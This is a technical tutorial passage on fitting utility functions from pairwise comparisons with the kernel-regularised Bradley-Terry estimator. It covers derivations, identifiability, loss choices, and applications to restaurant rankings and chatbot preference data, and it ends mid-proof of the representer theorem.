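# Learning a utility function from pairwise comparisons with kernels: the regularised Bradley-Terry estimator

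## Utilities, comparisons and kernels: the background

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. It usually produces a utility function f, which gives each item a number, with higher numbers for more preferred items. The data are comparisons, each recording that somebody picked one item, the winner w, over another, the loser l. The regularised Bradley-Terry estimator learns a utility function from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model and a kernel. The model converts a difference in utility into the probability of a choice. The kernel is a numerical measure of how similar two items are, and it allows each comparison to inform the estimated utilities of similar items that nobody has compared.

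The publisher of a city guide who wants to rank restaurants could ask every diner for a mark out of ten, or ask people who have eaten at two places which one was better. A company that trains a chatbot has the same two options when it wants to know which answers its customers like.

### Comparing and scoring

One diner's 6 out of ten is another diner's 8, and the same diner may grow stricter over the years. A comparison avoids most of this problem because one person judges both restaurants by the same standard. Scores contain more detail, though. A mark from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, and a comparison only two. You can also get comparisons by sorting a list of scores, but you can't recover the scores from the order. By that reasoning, scores should never do worse than comparisons.

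Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A hundred people took part in each task. The researchers randomly gave each person either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into orderings to count errors the same way in both groups.

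| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
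| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the error is the rate at which participants contradicted one another. Comparing produced less error than scoring on every task, by a wide margin for distances and a trivial one for taglines. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, so sorted scores cannot replace real comparisons.

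Fewer errors per answer do not by themselves make comparisons the better method, since each comparison yields at most one bit. Shah and colleagues also analysed the case of n judgements spread evenly over d items, with Gaussian noise, and found that the best achievable error is proportional to d/n under either method. Which method is better therefore depends on the noise levels and not on the number of items or judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives the rule that comparisons are better when their noise variance, multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of the utilities, is below the noise variance of the scores. A practitioner can estimate both noise levels from a small pilot on questions with known answers.

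The advantage is smaller among experts, and it varies. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Agreement between the experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The researchers still kept the ratings, because comparisons alone yield a scale with arbitrary units and no way to rank a landscape against a flower painting when nobody has compared the two. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller advantage among professional translators. When the translators picked the better of two translations instead of marking the errors in one at a time, agreement rose only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English, and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English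 to German. It rose further, to 0.251 and 0.359, when they marked errors with both versions in view, so seeing the alternatives side by side may matter more than choosing between them.

Some evidence suggests that ratings and direct comparisons do not measure quite the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for chatbot answers. For human judges, the order implied by the ratings contradicted the direct comparison in 58% of cases, though this overstates the conflict somewhat because it includes cases where one method produced a tie and the other a preference. In examples that the researchers examined, people had favoured a dense answer when rating and an accurate one when comparing. People also don't always make the same judgment twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three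 days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect if close calls are partly chance.

Language models also serve as judges, and the evidence on whether they should compare or score is mixed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that model judges are more reliable when they compare than when they score, but that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first, and up to 25 points more in the worst case. The standard remedy is to show each pair in both orders. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds that an assertive tone or greater length sways model judges more when they compare than when they give absolute scores. Both findings can be true, since a judge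 who always prefers the longer answer is consistent. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that human annotators who cannot follow a piece of code may also judge it by its style. Comparing is usually quicker and often less noisy than scoring, but it does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Because the same person may answer the same question differently on two days, a usable model must give each answer a probability. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that w beats l with probability

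P(w beats l) = s(f(w) − f(l)), where s(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)).

The function s is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp f(w) gives an equivalent form:

P(w beats l) = exp f(w) / (exp f(w) + exp f(l)).

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive "worth", exp f, where f is its utility. An item's probability of winning a comparison is its share of the two items' total worth. The odds that w beats l are therefore exp(f(w) − f(l)), so each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Items of equal utility each win 50% of the time. A lead of 1 unit gives the better item a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

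The formula depends only on differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility changes no probability, so comparisons cannot establish where zero lies. Zhao and colleagues met this difficulty with their paintings. The unit of f also depends on how noisy the judges are. If they become more careful, every fitted difference grows, even though their tastes have not changed.

The model also implies that odds multiply along a chain. If restaurant A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount that I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this rule, with a single strength for each item, is enough to derive the model. The rule is a strong assumption, and it fails when judgements are circular, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually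 beating A.

### Where the logistic curve comes from

The model can also be derived from assumptions about how people choose. Suppose that a person perceives an item's utility with a random error, Y(w) = f(w) + e(w), and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. Suppose also that the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that e is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). Let u = exp f(w) and v = exp f(l).

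The loser's felt utility Y(l) then lies below x with probability exp(−v exp(−x)), and the winner's has density u exp(−x) exp(−u exp(−x)) at x. Item w wins if Y(l) falls below Y(w). Multiplying the density by the probability and adding up over all x gives

P(w beats l) = ∫ u exp(−x) exp(−(u + v) exp(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = exp(−x) turns this into u times the integral of exp(−(u + v)t) from zero to infinity, which is u/(u + v), the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference of two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, so a shorter derivation can start from that distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model this way, assuming that the difference between the two felt scores follows a logistic distribution with scale 1.

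The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had earlier proposed the same kind of model with Gaussian errors. If each error has standard deviation σ, the probability that w wins becomes Φ((f(w) − f(l))/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report an explanation of the difference between the two models that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its error tends towards a Gaussian, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of those stimuli, its error tends, for many common distributions, towards a Gumbel, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

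Nobody can observe these stimuli, so the choice rests mostly on convenience, and the fitted models are usually very similar. With σ chosen so that both models have the same overall spread, leads of 1, 2 and 5 units give the favourite a 71%, 86% and 99.7% chance of winning under Thurstone's model. The models differ in the tail, where upsets at a lead of 5 occur about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 340 under the Gaussian model, and the gap widens quickly at larger leads. A misclick against a strong favourite therefore distorts a Gaussian fit more than a logistic one.

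### A short history

In 1927, Thurstone published his model for measuring sensations and attitudes. Ernst Zermelo developed the logistic version soon after, while working out how to rate chess players from an incomplete tournament. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) date his paper to 1929 in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, while Hamilton and colleagues date it to 1928. Little further work followed until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model, which is now named after them.

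In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the Bradley-Terry model a different foundation. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the chances of picking two items does not depend on what else is available. When only two items are available, the axiom yields the Bradley-Terry formula, which is why the model is often called Bradley-Terry-Luce. Arpad Elo's chess rating system uses a closely related model. After each game, it adjusts both players' ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was.

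### Why one number per item is not enough

Zermelo wanted one number for each player in a small set. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, still starts from that version, in which every item has its own free parameter and fitting means finding the parameters that make the observed results most probable. The approach works if there are few items and many comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had 50 paintings in each category, which gives 1,225 possible pairs per category, and their experts judged half of them.

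A city with 10,000 restaurants has about 50 million pairs. Most restaurants will appear in only a few comparisons, and many in none. A restaurant that never appears has no term in the likelihood, so any utility fits it equally well. If a restaurant has won its only three comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its utility increases, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the estimates are finite if and only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first.

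Chatbot answers are an even harder case, because nobody has judged the next answer the system will write. Fageot and colleagues avoid the infinite estimates by assuming a Gaussian prior with mean zero for the scores. An item without comparisons then receives a score of zero, which is finite but gives no information about the item.

Estimating fewer numbers requires some description of the items. If the guide records each restaurant's price, cuisine and noise level, it can write the utility as a function of these features and estimate a few weights instead of 10,000 separate numbers. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies this setting, in which the observed comparisons are a negligible fraction of the possible ones and the estimate has to generalise to the rest. The paper models utility as a weighted sum of the features.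 A weighted sum of raw features can only go up or down as the price rises, so it cannot represent a preference for moderate prices. Kernels allow utilities that rise and then fall, without requiring anyone to guess the right features by hand.

### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel k takes two items and returns a number that measures their similarity. It must be symmetric, so that k(x, x') = k(x', x), and positive semi-definite, which means that for any items x1, ..., xn and any real weights c1, ..., cn, the sum of ci cj k(xi, xj) over all i and j is never negative. These two conditions guarantee that there is a feature map φ that turns each item into a vector, possibly infinitely long, such that k(x, x') is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x').

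Two kernels cover much of what people use. The linear kernel is the ordinary inner product, k(x, x') = x · x', and its feature map leaves the list of features as it is. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²)).

The kernel equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the length-scale ℓ. Its feature vectors have infinitely many entries, but the formula gives their inner products directly, so nobody has to write them out.

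A kernel also generates a space of functions. Fix an item z, and let k(·, z) stand for the function "similarity to z", which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump centred on z. Weighted sums of such functions,

f = a1 k(·, x1) + ... + am k(·, xm),

are the building material. Next, define the inner product of k(·, x) and k(·, z) to be k(x, z), and extend the definition to weighted sums in the usual way. Adding the limits of these sums completes the space, which mathematicians call the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The name comes from the reproducing property, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩: the value of a function at x equals its inner product with k(·, x). For a weighted sum this takes one line to check, since the inner product is a1 k(x1, x) + ... + am k(xm, x), and that is f(x).

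With the linear kernel, the space contains only the functions f(x) = β · x. The Gaussian kernel generates a far richer space. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that functions in the spaces of common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on a closed, bounded region.

An inner product brings a notion of size with it. The squared RKHS norm of the weighted sum above is

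‖f‖² = the sum over all i and j of ai aj k(xi, xj).

For the linear kernel, the norm is the length of β. For the Gaussian kernel, it measures how sharply the function varies. For example, suppose restaurants A and B have similarity k(A, B) = 0.5, which means they are about 1.2 length-scales apart, and take f = k(·, A) − k(·, B). Then f(A) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and f(B) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The difference is 1, so A beats B 73% of the time. The squared norm of f is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

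Suppose instead that the restaurants are nearly alike, with k(A, B) = 0.9. The function k(·, A) − k(·, B) now gives a difference of only 0.2. To restore the difference of 1 one must multiply the function by 5, and the squared norm becomes 25 × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 5. The same preference has become five times as expensive, because it now holds between two places that the kernel treats as almost the same. At a similarity of 0.99 the figure would be 50. No other function does it more cheaply, since the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for every f in the space,

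|f(w) − f(l)| ≤ ‖f‖ × √(k(w, w) + k(l, l) − 2k(w, l)).

A function with a small norm cannot assign very different utilities to similar items, so the estimator adds a penalty on the norm to its measure of fit.

The same example shows how the model shares information between items. With k(A, B) = 0.5 as before, we can add a restaurant C that nobody has compared with anything, with similarity 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. Its utility is f(C) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, close to that of A, and the model predicts that C would beat B 71% of the time. The prediction would be just as confident if the kernel were poorly chosen. The older approach is the extreme case in which the kernel equals 1 for an item paired with itself and 0 otherwise. No item then resembles any other, C gets a utility of zero, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared scores.

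### Earlier and related methods

Kernels entered preference learning through the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Ralf Herbrich and colleagues, around 2000, and Thorsten Joachims, in 2002, adapted it to ranking. Their methods fit a utility function by penalising its size and any shortfall when a winner's utility doesn't exceed the loser's by a fixed margin. Joachims trained his on the clicks of search-engine users. A ranking support vector machine produces an order but no probabilities. Replacing the shortfall penalty with the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability gives the regularised estimator.

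In 2005, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani used a Bayesian method, with a Gaussian process as the prior for the unknown utility and Thurstone's Gaussian noise in the comparisons. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here the kernel is its covariance. The method gives a distribution over plausible utilities rather than a single best one. Stanford's materials present the same construction with the Bradley-Terry model in place of Thurstone's.

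The kernelised logistic estimator in its present form owes much to research on bandits and Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm chooses which pair to compare next and tries to find the best item in few comparisons. Two 2024 papers, one by Pásztor and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, analysed the estimator. In 2025, Kayal and colleagues presented an algorithm and tested it on synthetic functions and Yelp reviews. They proved that, for common kernels, the number of comparisons needed to find a near-optimal item is of the same order as the number of numerical scores needed. Their proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the utility lies in the space of a known kernel. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses the same estimator and makes the same assumption about the utility.

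## Writing down what the estimator minimises

Suppose a restaurant guide has collected n comparisons, and comparison i records that wᵢ beat lᵢ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that outcome had probability s(f(wᵢ) − f(lᵢ)). If the outcomes are independent of one another once f is given, the probability of the whole record is the product of these n terms. The product, viewed as a function of f, is the likelihood. Taking its negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and −log s(a) equals log(1 + exp(−a)). The regularised estimator is the function f that minimises this sum plus a penalty on its size:

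J(f) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(f(wᵢ) − f(lᵢ)))) + (λ/2)‖f‖².

Here ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm and λ is a positive number the user chooses. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause minimise the same expression in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, but write it with a label y that is 1 if the first item won and 0 if the second did. The two forms agree because 1 − s(a) = s(−a).

Each term of the sum is a logistic loss, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the observed result. A comparison between items of equal utility adds log 2, or 0.69. A comparison adds 0.13 if the winner's utility is 2 units higher than the loser's, 2.13 if it is 2 units lower, and 5.01 if it is 5 units lower. Some papers average the loss over the n comparisons instead of summing it. To get the same estimate, the penalty weight must then be λ/n, so with 1,000 comparisons a λ of 1 becomes 0.001.

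Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the comparisons are independent, which the Bradley-Terry formula alone does not imply. Forty comparisons from one diner all reflect that diner's tastes, yet the objective gives them as much weight as forty from different people. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that the usual independence assumption also treats the choice of which items to compare as unrelated to their utilities. This is less plausible when readers mostly try restaurants they expect to like.

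### One minimiser, of limited size

The loss log(1 + exp(−d)) has second derivative s(d)(1 − s(d)), which is positive everywhere, so the loss is convex in the difference d. Since d depends linearly on f, the sum of the losses is convex in f: its value at the midpoint of two functions is at most the average of its values at the two. It is not strictly convex, because two functions that differ only at restaurants nobody has compared have the same loss. The penalty makes up for this. For any f and g in the space,

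‖(f + g)/2‖² = ½‖f‖² + ½‖g‖² − ¼‖f − g‖²,

and therefore

J((f + g)/2) ≤ ½J(f) + ½J(g) − (λ/8)‖f − g‖².

If two different functions both attained the minimum, the objective would be lower at their midpoint, which is impossible. So there is at most one minimiser.

The same inequality shows that a minimiser exists. Let m be the greatest lower bound of J, and take two functions f and g for which J(f) and J(g) are within ε of m. J is at least m at their midpoint, so the inequality gives ‖f − g‖² ≤ 8ε/λ. Any sequence of functions along which J approaches m is therefore Cauchy. The RKHS is complete, so the sequence converges to a function in the space, and J equals m at that function because J is continuous.

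Comparing the minimiser with the function f = 0 limits its size. At f = 0 every comparison is a coin toss and the penalty vanishes, so J(0) = n log 2. The minimiser f̂ can't do worse, and its losses are positive, so (λ/2)‖f̂‖² is at most n log 2, or

‖f̂‖² ≤ 2n log 2 / λ.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a function with a finite norm has finite utility differences. No fitted probability is ever exactly 0 or 1.

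The bound is usually loose. Take a single comparison in which restaurant A beat restaurant B, with k(A, B) = 0.5. The smallest squared norm of any function whose values at A and B differ by d is d², so J reduces to log(1 + exp(−d)) + (λ/2)d². This is smallest where λd = s(−d). With λ = 1 the solution is d = 0.40, and the model gives A a 60% chance of winning again. The squared norm is 0.16, while the bound is 1.39. If the two restaurants had a similarity of 0.9, the predicted chance after the same win would be only 52%.

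### Why the penalty is needed

In the example with a similarity of 0.5, lowering λ to 0.1 raises the prediction from 60% to 84%, and lowering it to 0.01 raises it to 97%. With no penalty there is no solution, because a larger difference always fits a single win better. The same thing happens whenever some function f orders every comparison correctly, with f(wᵢ) above f(lᵢ) for every i. Multiplying f by larger and larger constants brings the total loss closer to zero without reaching it, so the likelihood has no maximum and the utilities grow without bound.

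When each item in a finite list has its own free utility, the estimates are finite if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Hamilton and colleagues report this condition, which L. R. Ford published in 1957. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo with it too. Equivalently, for any two items i and j, there must be a chain of items from i to j in which each item has beaten the next.

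To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no item in group T has ever beaten an item in group S. Raising every utility in S by the same amount leaves the differences within each group unchanged and makes every win of S over T more probable, so the loss keeps falling as that amount grows. To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose that the chains exist but f(i) − f(j) grows without limit. Along the chain of wins from j to i, the differences between winner and loser add up to f(j) − f(i), which tends to minus infinity. The probability of at least one of those wins must then tend to zero, so the loss grows without limit. *ChoiceRank* (2016), a paper on inferring preferences from traffic in networks, uses this argument for a related model.

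Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out what happens when the condition fails. If chains of wins run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If chains run only one way, the item they start from beats the other with a fitted probability of 1. If there is no chain at all, any probability fits equally well. Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, that D beat A, and that E beat F. Then A, B and C get equal, finite utilities. D beats each of them with a fitted probability of 1, and E beats F with the same probability. No chain of wins links E and A, so any probability fits that pair equally well. Butler and Whelan also warn that when an iterative fitting program reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates don't exist.

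Collecting more data can make the problem less likely. Bong and Rinaldo prove a sufficient condition that allows for any pattern of comparisons and any gap between the best and worst items. If a guide compared every pair among 10,000 restaurants once, and the best was no more than 5.6 units ahead of the worst, their theorem implies that Ford's condition would hold with a probability of at least 98%. But that would take about 50 million comparisons, and real records are far sparser.

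The likelihood can lack a maximum even with a flexible kernel. A kernel is strictly positive definite if, for distinct items, the sum of ci cj k(xi, xj) is zero only when every weight is zero. The Gaussian kernel has this property. The matrix of similarities between m distinct items is then invertible, so for any m target values, some function in the RKHS takes those values at the items. If the comparisons contain no cycle, we can list the items so that every winner comes before the items it beat, and assign them the values m, m − 1, down to 1. Some function in the RKHS takes these values, so it orders every comparison correctly and the likelihood has no maximum.

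Chatbot data are an extreme case. If each answer appears in only one comparison, no cycle can arise. As long as the answers have distinct features, a Gaussian kernel can give every recorded judgement, including misclicks, a probability arbitrarily close to 1. A linear kernel on price alone is much less flexible, and its utilities grow without bound only if the more expensive restaurant always won or the cheaper one always did.

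Even when Ford's condition holds, the likelihood determines only the differences in utility among the items that people have compared. The penalty determines the utility of every other item.

### Levels that comparisons do not determine

Comparisons determine f only up to an additive constant. When every item has its own free parameter, statisticians fix this constant by convention. Fang and colleagues list two common choices, making the utilities sum to zero and setting one reference item's utility to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that setting any weighted sum of the utilities to zero works, provided the weights do not add up to zero.

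The penalised estimator needs no such convention, because it selects the function with the smallest norm among all those that fit equally well. With the independent Gaussian priors that Fageot and colleagues use, the scores always sum to zero. With other kernels they may not. In the one-comparison example with λ = 1, A gets 0.20 and B gets −0.20, while a restaurant C with similarity 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B gets 0.16, so the three scores sum to 0.16. Pásztor and colleagues remove the constant by assuming that the building blocks of the space average to zero over all items. They note that an unknown constant doesn't change which item is best.

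It is more troublesome when items fall into groups and nobody compares items from different groups. Chatbot developers usually ask which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so each item is a prompt together with an answer, and the items sharing a prompt form a group. Adding a different constant to the utilities in each group leaves the probability of every observed comparison unchanged. As Bong and Rinaldo note, no amount of such data can rank items from different groups.

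The fitted utility ranks answers to different prompts even when nobody has compared them. Suppose that answer A beat answer B on one prompt, and answer C beat answer D on another. Suppose also that the kernel assigns a similarity of 0.5 to two answers to the same prompt and zero to answers to different prompts, and that λ = 1. The estimator then gives A and C a utility of 0.20 each and predicts that either is equally likely to beat the other. Yet both answers to the first prompt might be excellent and both answers to the second useless. A kernel that treated C as similar to A would produce different utilities, even though still nobody had compared A with C.

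This is harmless if the developer only wants the best answer to each prompt. It matters to anyone who sets one quality threshold for all prompts, or who concludes that the chatbot is better at recipes than at tax advice because its recipes score higher on average. Comparisons across groups would supply the missing information, but judges may find it odd to compare a recipe with a piece of tax advice.

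### When a utility difference is a log-odds

Within a group, the Bradley-Terry model makes f(w) − f(l) the logarithm of the odds that w wins. This interpretation requires the true link G, the increasing function that turns utility differences into choice probabilities, to be logistic. If G is unknown, the unit of utility has no meaning of its own, because doubling every utility and stretching G horizontally by a factor of two leaves every probability unchanged.

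The shape of f is also harder to determine. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies language-model training with a completely unknown link. With only two alternatives, the data determine their utility difference at best up to an increasing transformation. A third alternative helps because the utility difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. A transformation m that turns one acceptable set of differences into another must therefore satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the differences cover a whole range of values, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are multiplications by a positive constant. Kallus proves that, under such conditions, the utility is determined up to a positive scale and a separate shift for each prompt.

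*Sign-SZPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from preferences, is more pessimistic, calling recovery of the true reward under an unknown link "difficult, if not impossible". Its algorithm uses only which of two options tends to win. This pessimism is often relevant in practice, because Kallus's theorem requires the exact choice probabilities for a very rich set of answers, which a few thousand judgements do not provide.

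Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. In their setting, an agent collects rewards step by step, and the utility is the total with later rewards discounted. If judges compare fragments of behaviour with logistic noise of known strength, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including its level. The level is determined because the judges may compare fragments of different kinds, such as a single step and an empty fragment, whose total is zero by definition. If the judges see only complete runs from the start, the choice probabilities again leave a constant undetermined, along with some freedom in how the reward is spread over the steps.

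Comparisons reveal less if the judges never make mistakes, because the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of a difference. Without mistakes, the comparisons show only the order of the totals, and in some environments any change to the rewards that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero would produce the same choices. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result for noisy judges relies heavily on the exact form of the noise as well as on unlimited data.

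The size of a difference in utility matters when a decision involves chance. Suppose that three restaurants have utilities 0, 1 and 3. A diner who maximises expected utility would rather toss a coin between the worst and the best, for an average of 1.5, than go to the middle one. If the utilities are 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same, but the diner prefers the middle one. Comparisons between such gambles can therefore reveal the relative sizes of differences without the noise assumption. Skalse and colleagues show that, for judges who maximise expected utility, these comparisons determine the utilities up to a positive scale and an additive constant.

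Ge and colleagues find a similar gap with finite data. When utility is a weighted sum of features and the judges make no mistakes, a learner can efficiently predict the answers to new comparisons, but for many ways of drawing the pairs, no learner can recover the weights from a manageable number of comparisons. A fitted utility can therefore order items well even when its values are far from the true ones.

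The estimator returns a utility function even when none fits the true choice probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, without a penalty, the estimate converges as the data grow to the utility whose probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears, so two guides whose readers share the same tastes can end up with different utilities just because they compared different pairs. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model held and 6.6 when it did not.

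### The penalty as a prior

The objective also has a Bayesian interpretation. Before seeing any data, let f be a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k/λ. The utilities v of any m distinct items then have a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance K/λ, where K is the matrix of similarities between the items. If K is invertible, the logarithm of the prior density is

−(λ/2) vᵀK⁻¹v + constant.

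The function with weights a = K⁻¹v takes the values v at the items, and its squared norm is aᵀKa = vᵀK⁻¹v. No function with those values has a smaller norm. The log-likelihood plus the log-prior therefore equals −J, up to a constant, so the posterior mode, the utilities with the highest posterior density, gives the values of the regularised estimator at those items.

Adding items to the list doesn't change the mode at the old ones. This statement about the mode applies only to finite lists of items, because there is no density over whole functions to maximise. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, a draw from the process almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm.

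Under this interpretation, λ sets how strong we expect preferences to be. If k(x, x) = 1 and two restaurants have a similarity of 0.5, their utility difference has a prior variance of 1/λ. With λ = 1 the standard deviation is 1, so before seeing any data we expect the better restaurant to win less than 73% of the time in about two thirds of such pairs. With λ = 0.01 the standard deviation is 10, so we expect most choices to be nearly certain. Few people would believe that about restaurants, but it may suit comparisons between a fluent answer and gibberish.

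The posterior mode is a single point and generally differs from the posterior mean. After A's single win over B, with λ = 1, the posterior mode of their difference is 0.40 and the mean is 0.41. The gap can be much wider when the posterior is skewed. The mode and mean coincide when the noise is Gaussian and the loss is squared. In that case, the kernel ridge estimator, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the RKHS norm, equals the posterior mean of Gaussian process regression. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018) give this equality as the standard example of the link between the two fields in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*.

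### Other losses

Other losses can replace the logistic loss while the penalty stays the same. The probit loss comes from Thurstone's Gaussian noise, the hinge loss from the ranking support vector machine, and the squared loss from ordinary regression. All four losses are convex, so each gives a unique minimiser with the penalty. They differ in how strongly a comparison pushes the two utilities apart. The table shows the strength of this push, which is the rate at which the loss falls as the winner's lead d = f(w) − f(l) grows. The probit loss is scaled so that its noise has the same spread as the logistic noise.

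| Loss | Formula | Winner 3 ahead | Level | Winner 5 behind | Winner 10 behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−d)) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Probit | −log Φ(d/1.81) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.69 | 3.13 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | (1 − d)²/2 | −2 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Suppose that A beats B in 73% of a very large number of comparisons, so that the penalty hardly matters. The logistic loss then gives a utility difference of about 1, which is the log-odds of 73%. The probit loss gives the difference that corresponds to 73% under the Gaussian curve. The hinge loss also gives a difference of 1, but it would give the same difference if A won 51% or 99% of the time. It has no noise model, and its fitted differences do not measure how often people disagree.

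The squared loss gives 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. It treats the winning probability as linear in the difference d, equal to (1 + d)/2. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, each difference is 0.8. The differences add to 1.6, so the predicted probability that A beats C is 130%, which is impossible. The squared loss also penalises a winner for being too far ahead, which is why the table has a negative entry. Pásztor and colleagues report that kernel ridge regression on yes-or-no outcomes uses the data less efficiently than the logistic loss. The squared loss is more reasonable when judges say by how much they prefer an item.

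Fang and colleagues mention another argument for the logistic curve. Among all ways of assigning probabilities to pairs that produce a given expected score for each item, the Bradley-Terry model has the largest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond those scores. This makes it a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people's errors are logistic.

The losses differ most on surprising results. When a restaurant beats one whose estimated utility is 10 units higher, the logistic push is 1, the probit push is about three times as large, and the squared push is eleven times as large. A larger push corrects the estimate faster if the upset is real, but distorts it more if somebody clicked the wrong button.

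Because the logistic push never exceeds 1, one can bound that damage. Adding a single comparison between w and l changes the fitted function, measured in the RKHS norm, by at most

√(k(w, w) + k(l, l) − 2k(w, l)) / λ.

With λ = 1 and a similarity of 0.5, the change is at most 1, however surprising the new result is. Fageot and colleagues prove a similar bound for models with a separate score for each item. They wanted it for Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos and misclicks are common. The hinge loss also limits the change, but the probit and squared losses set no fixed limit because their gradients keep growing with the size of the upset.

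## Reducing the problem to one number per comparison

The minimiser of J is a whole function, and for the Gaussian kernel it lies in an infinite-dimensional space that no computer can search directly. The search is unnecessary, because the minimiser is always a weighted sum of n known functions, one for each comparison. For comparison i, let

gᵢ = k(·, wᵢ) − k(·, lᵢ),

which is the similarity to the winner minus the similarity to the loser. The representer theorem states that the minimiser has the form

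f̂ = α₁g₁ + ... + αₙgₙ

for some real weights α₁, ..., αₙ. With 1,000 comparisons, the problem has 1,000 unknowns, however many features describe each restaurant.

### Proof of the representer theorem

The reproducing property turns each predicted difference into an inner product:

f(wᵢ) − f(lᵢ) = ⟨f, k(·, wᵢ)⟩ − ⟨f, k(·, lᵢ)⟩ = ⟨f, gᵢ⟩.

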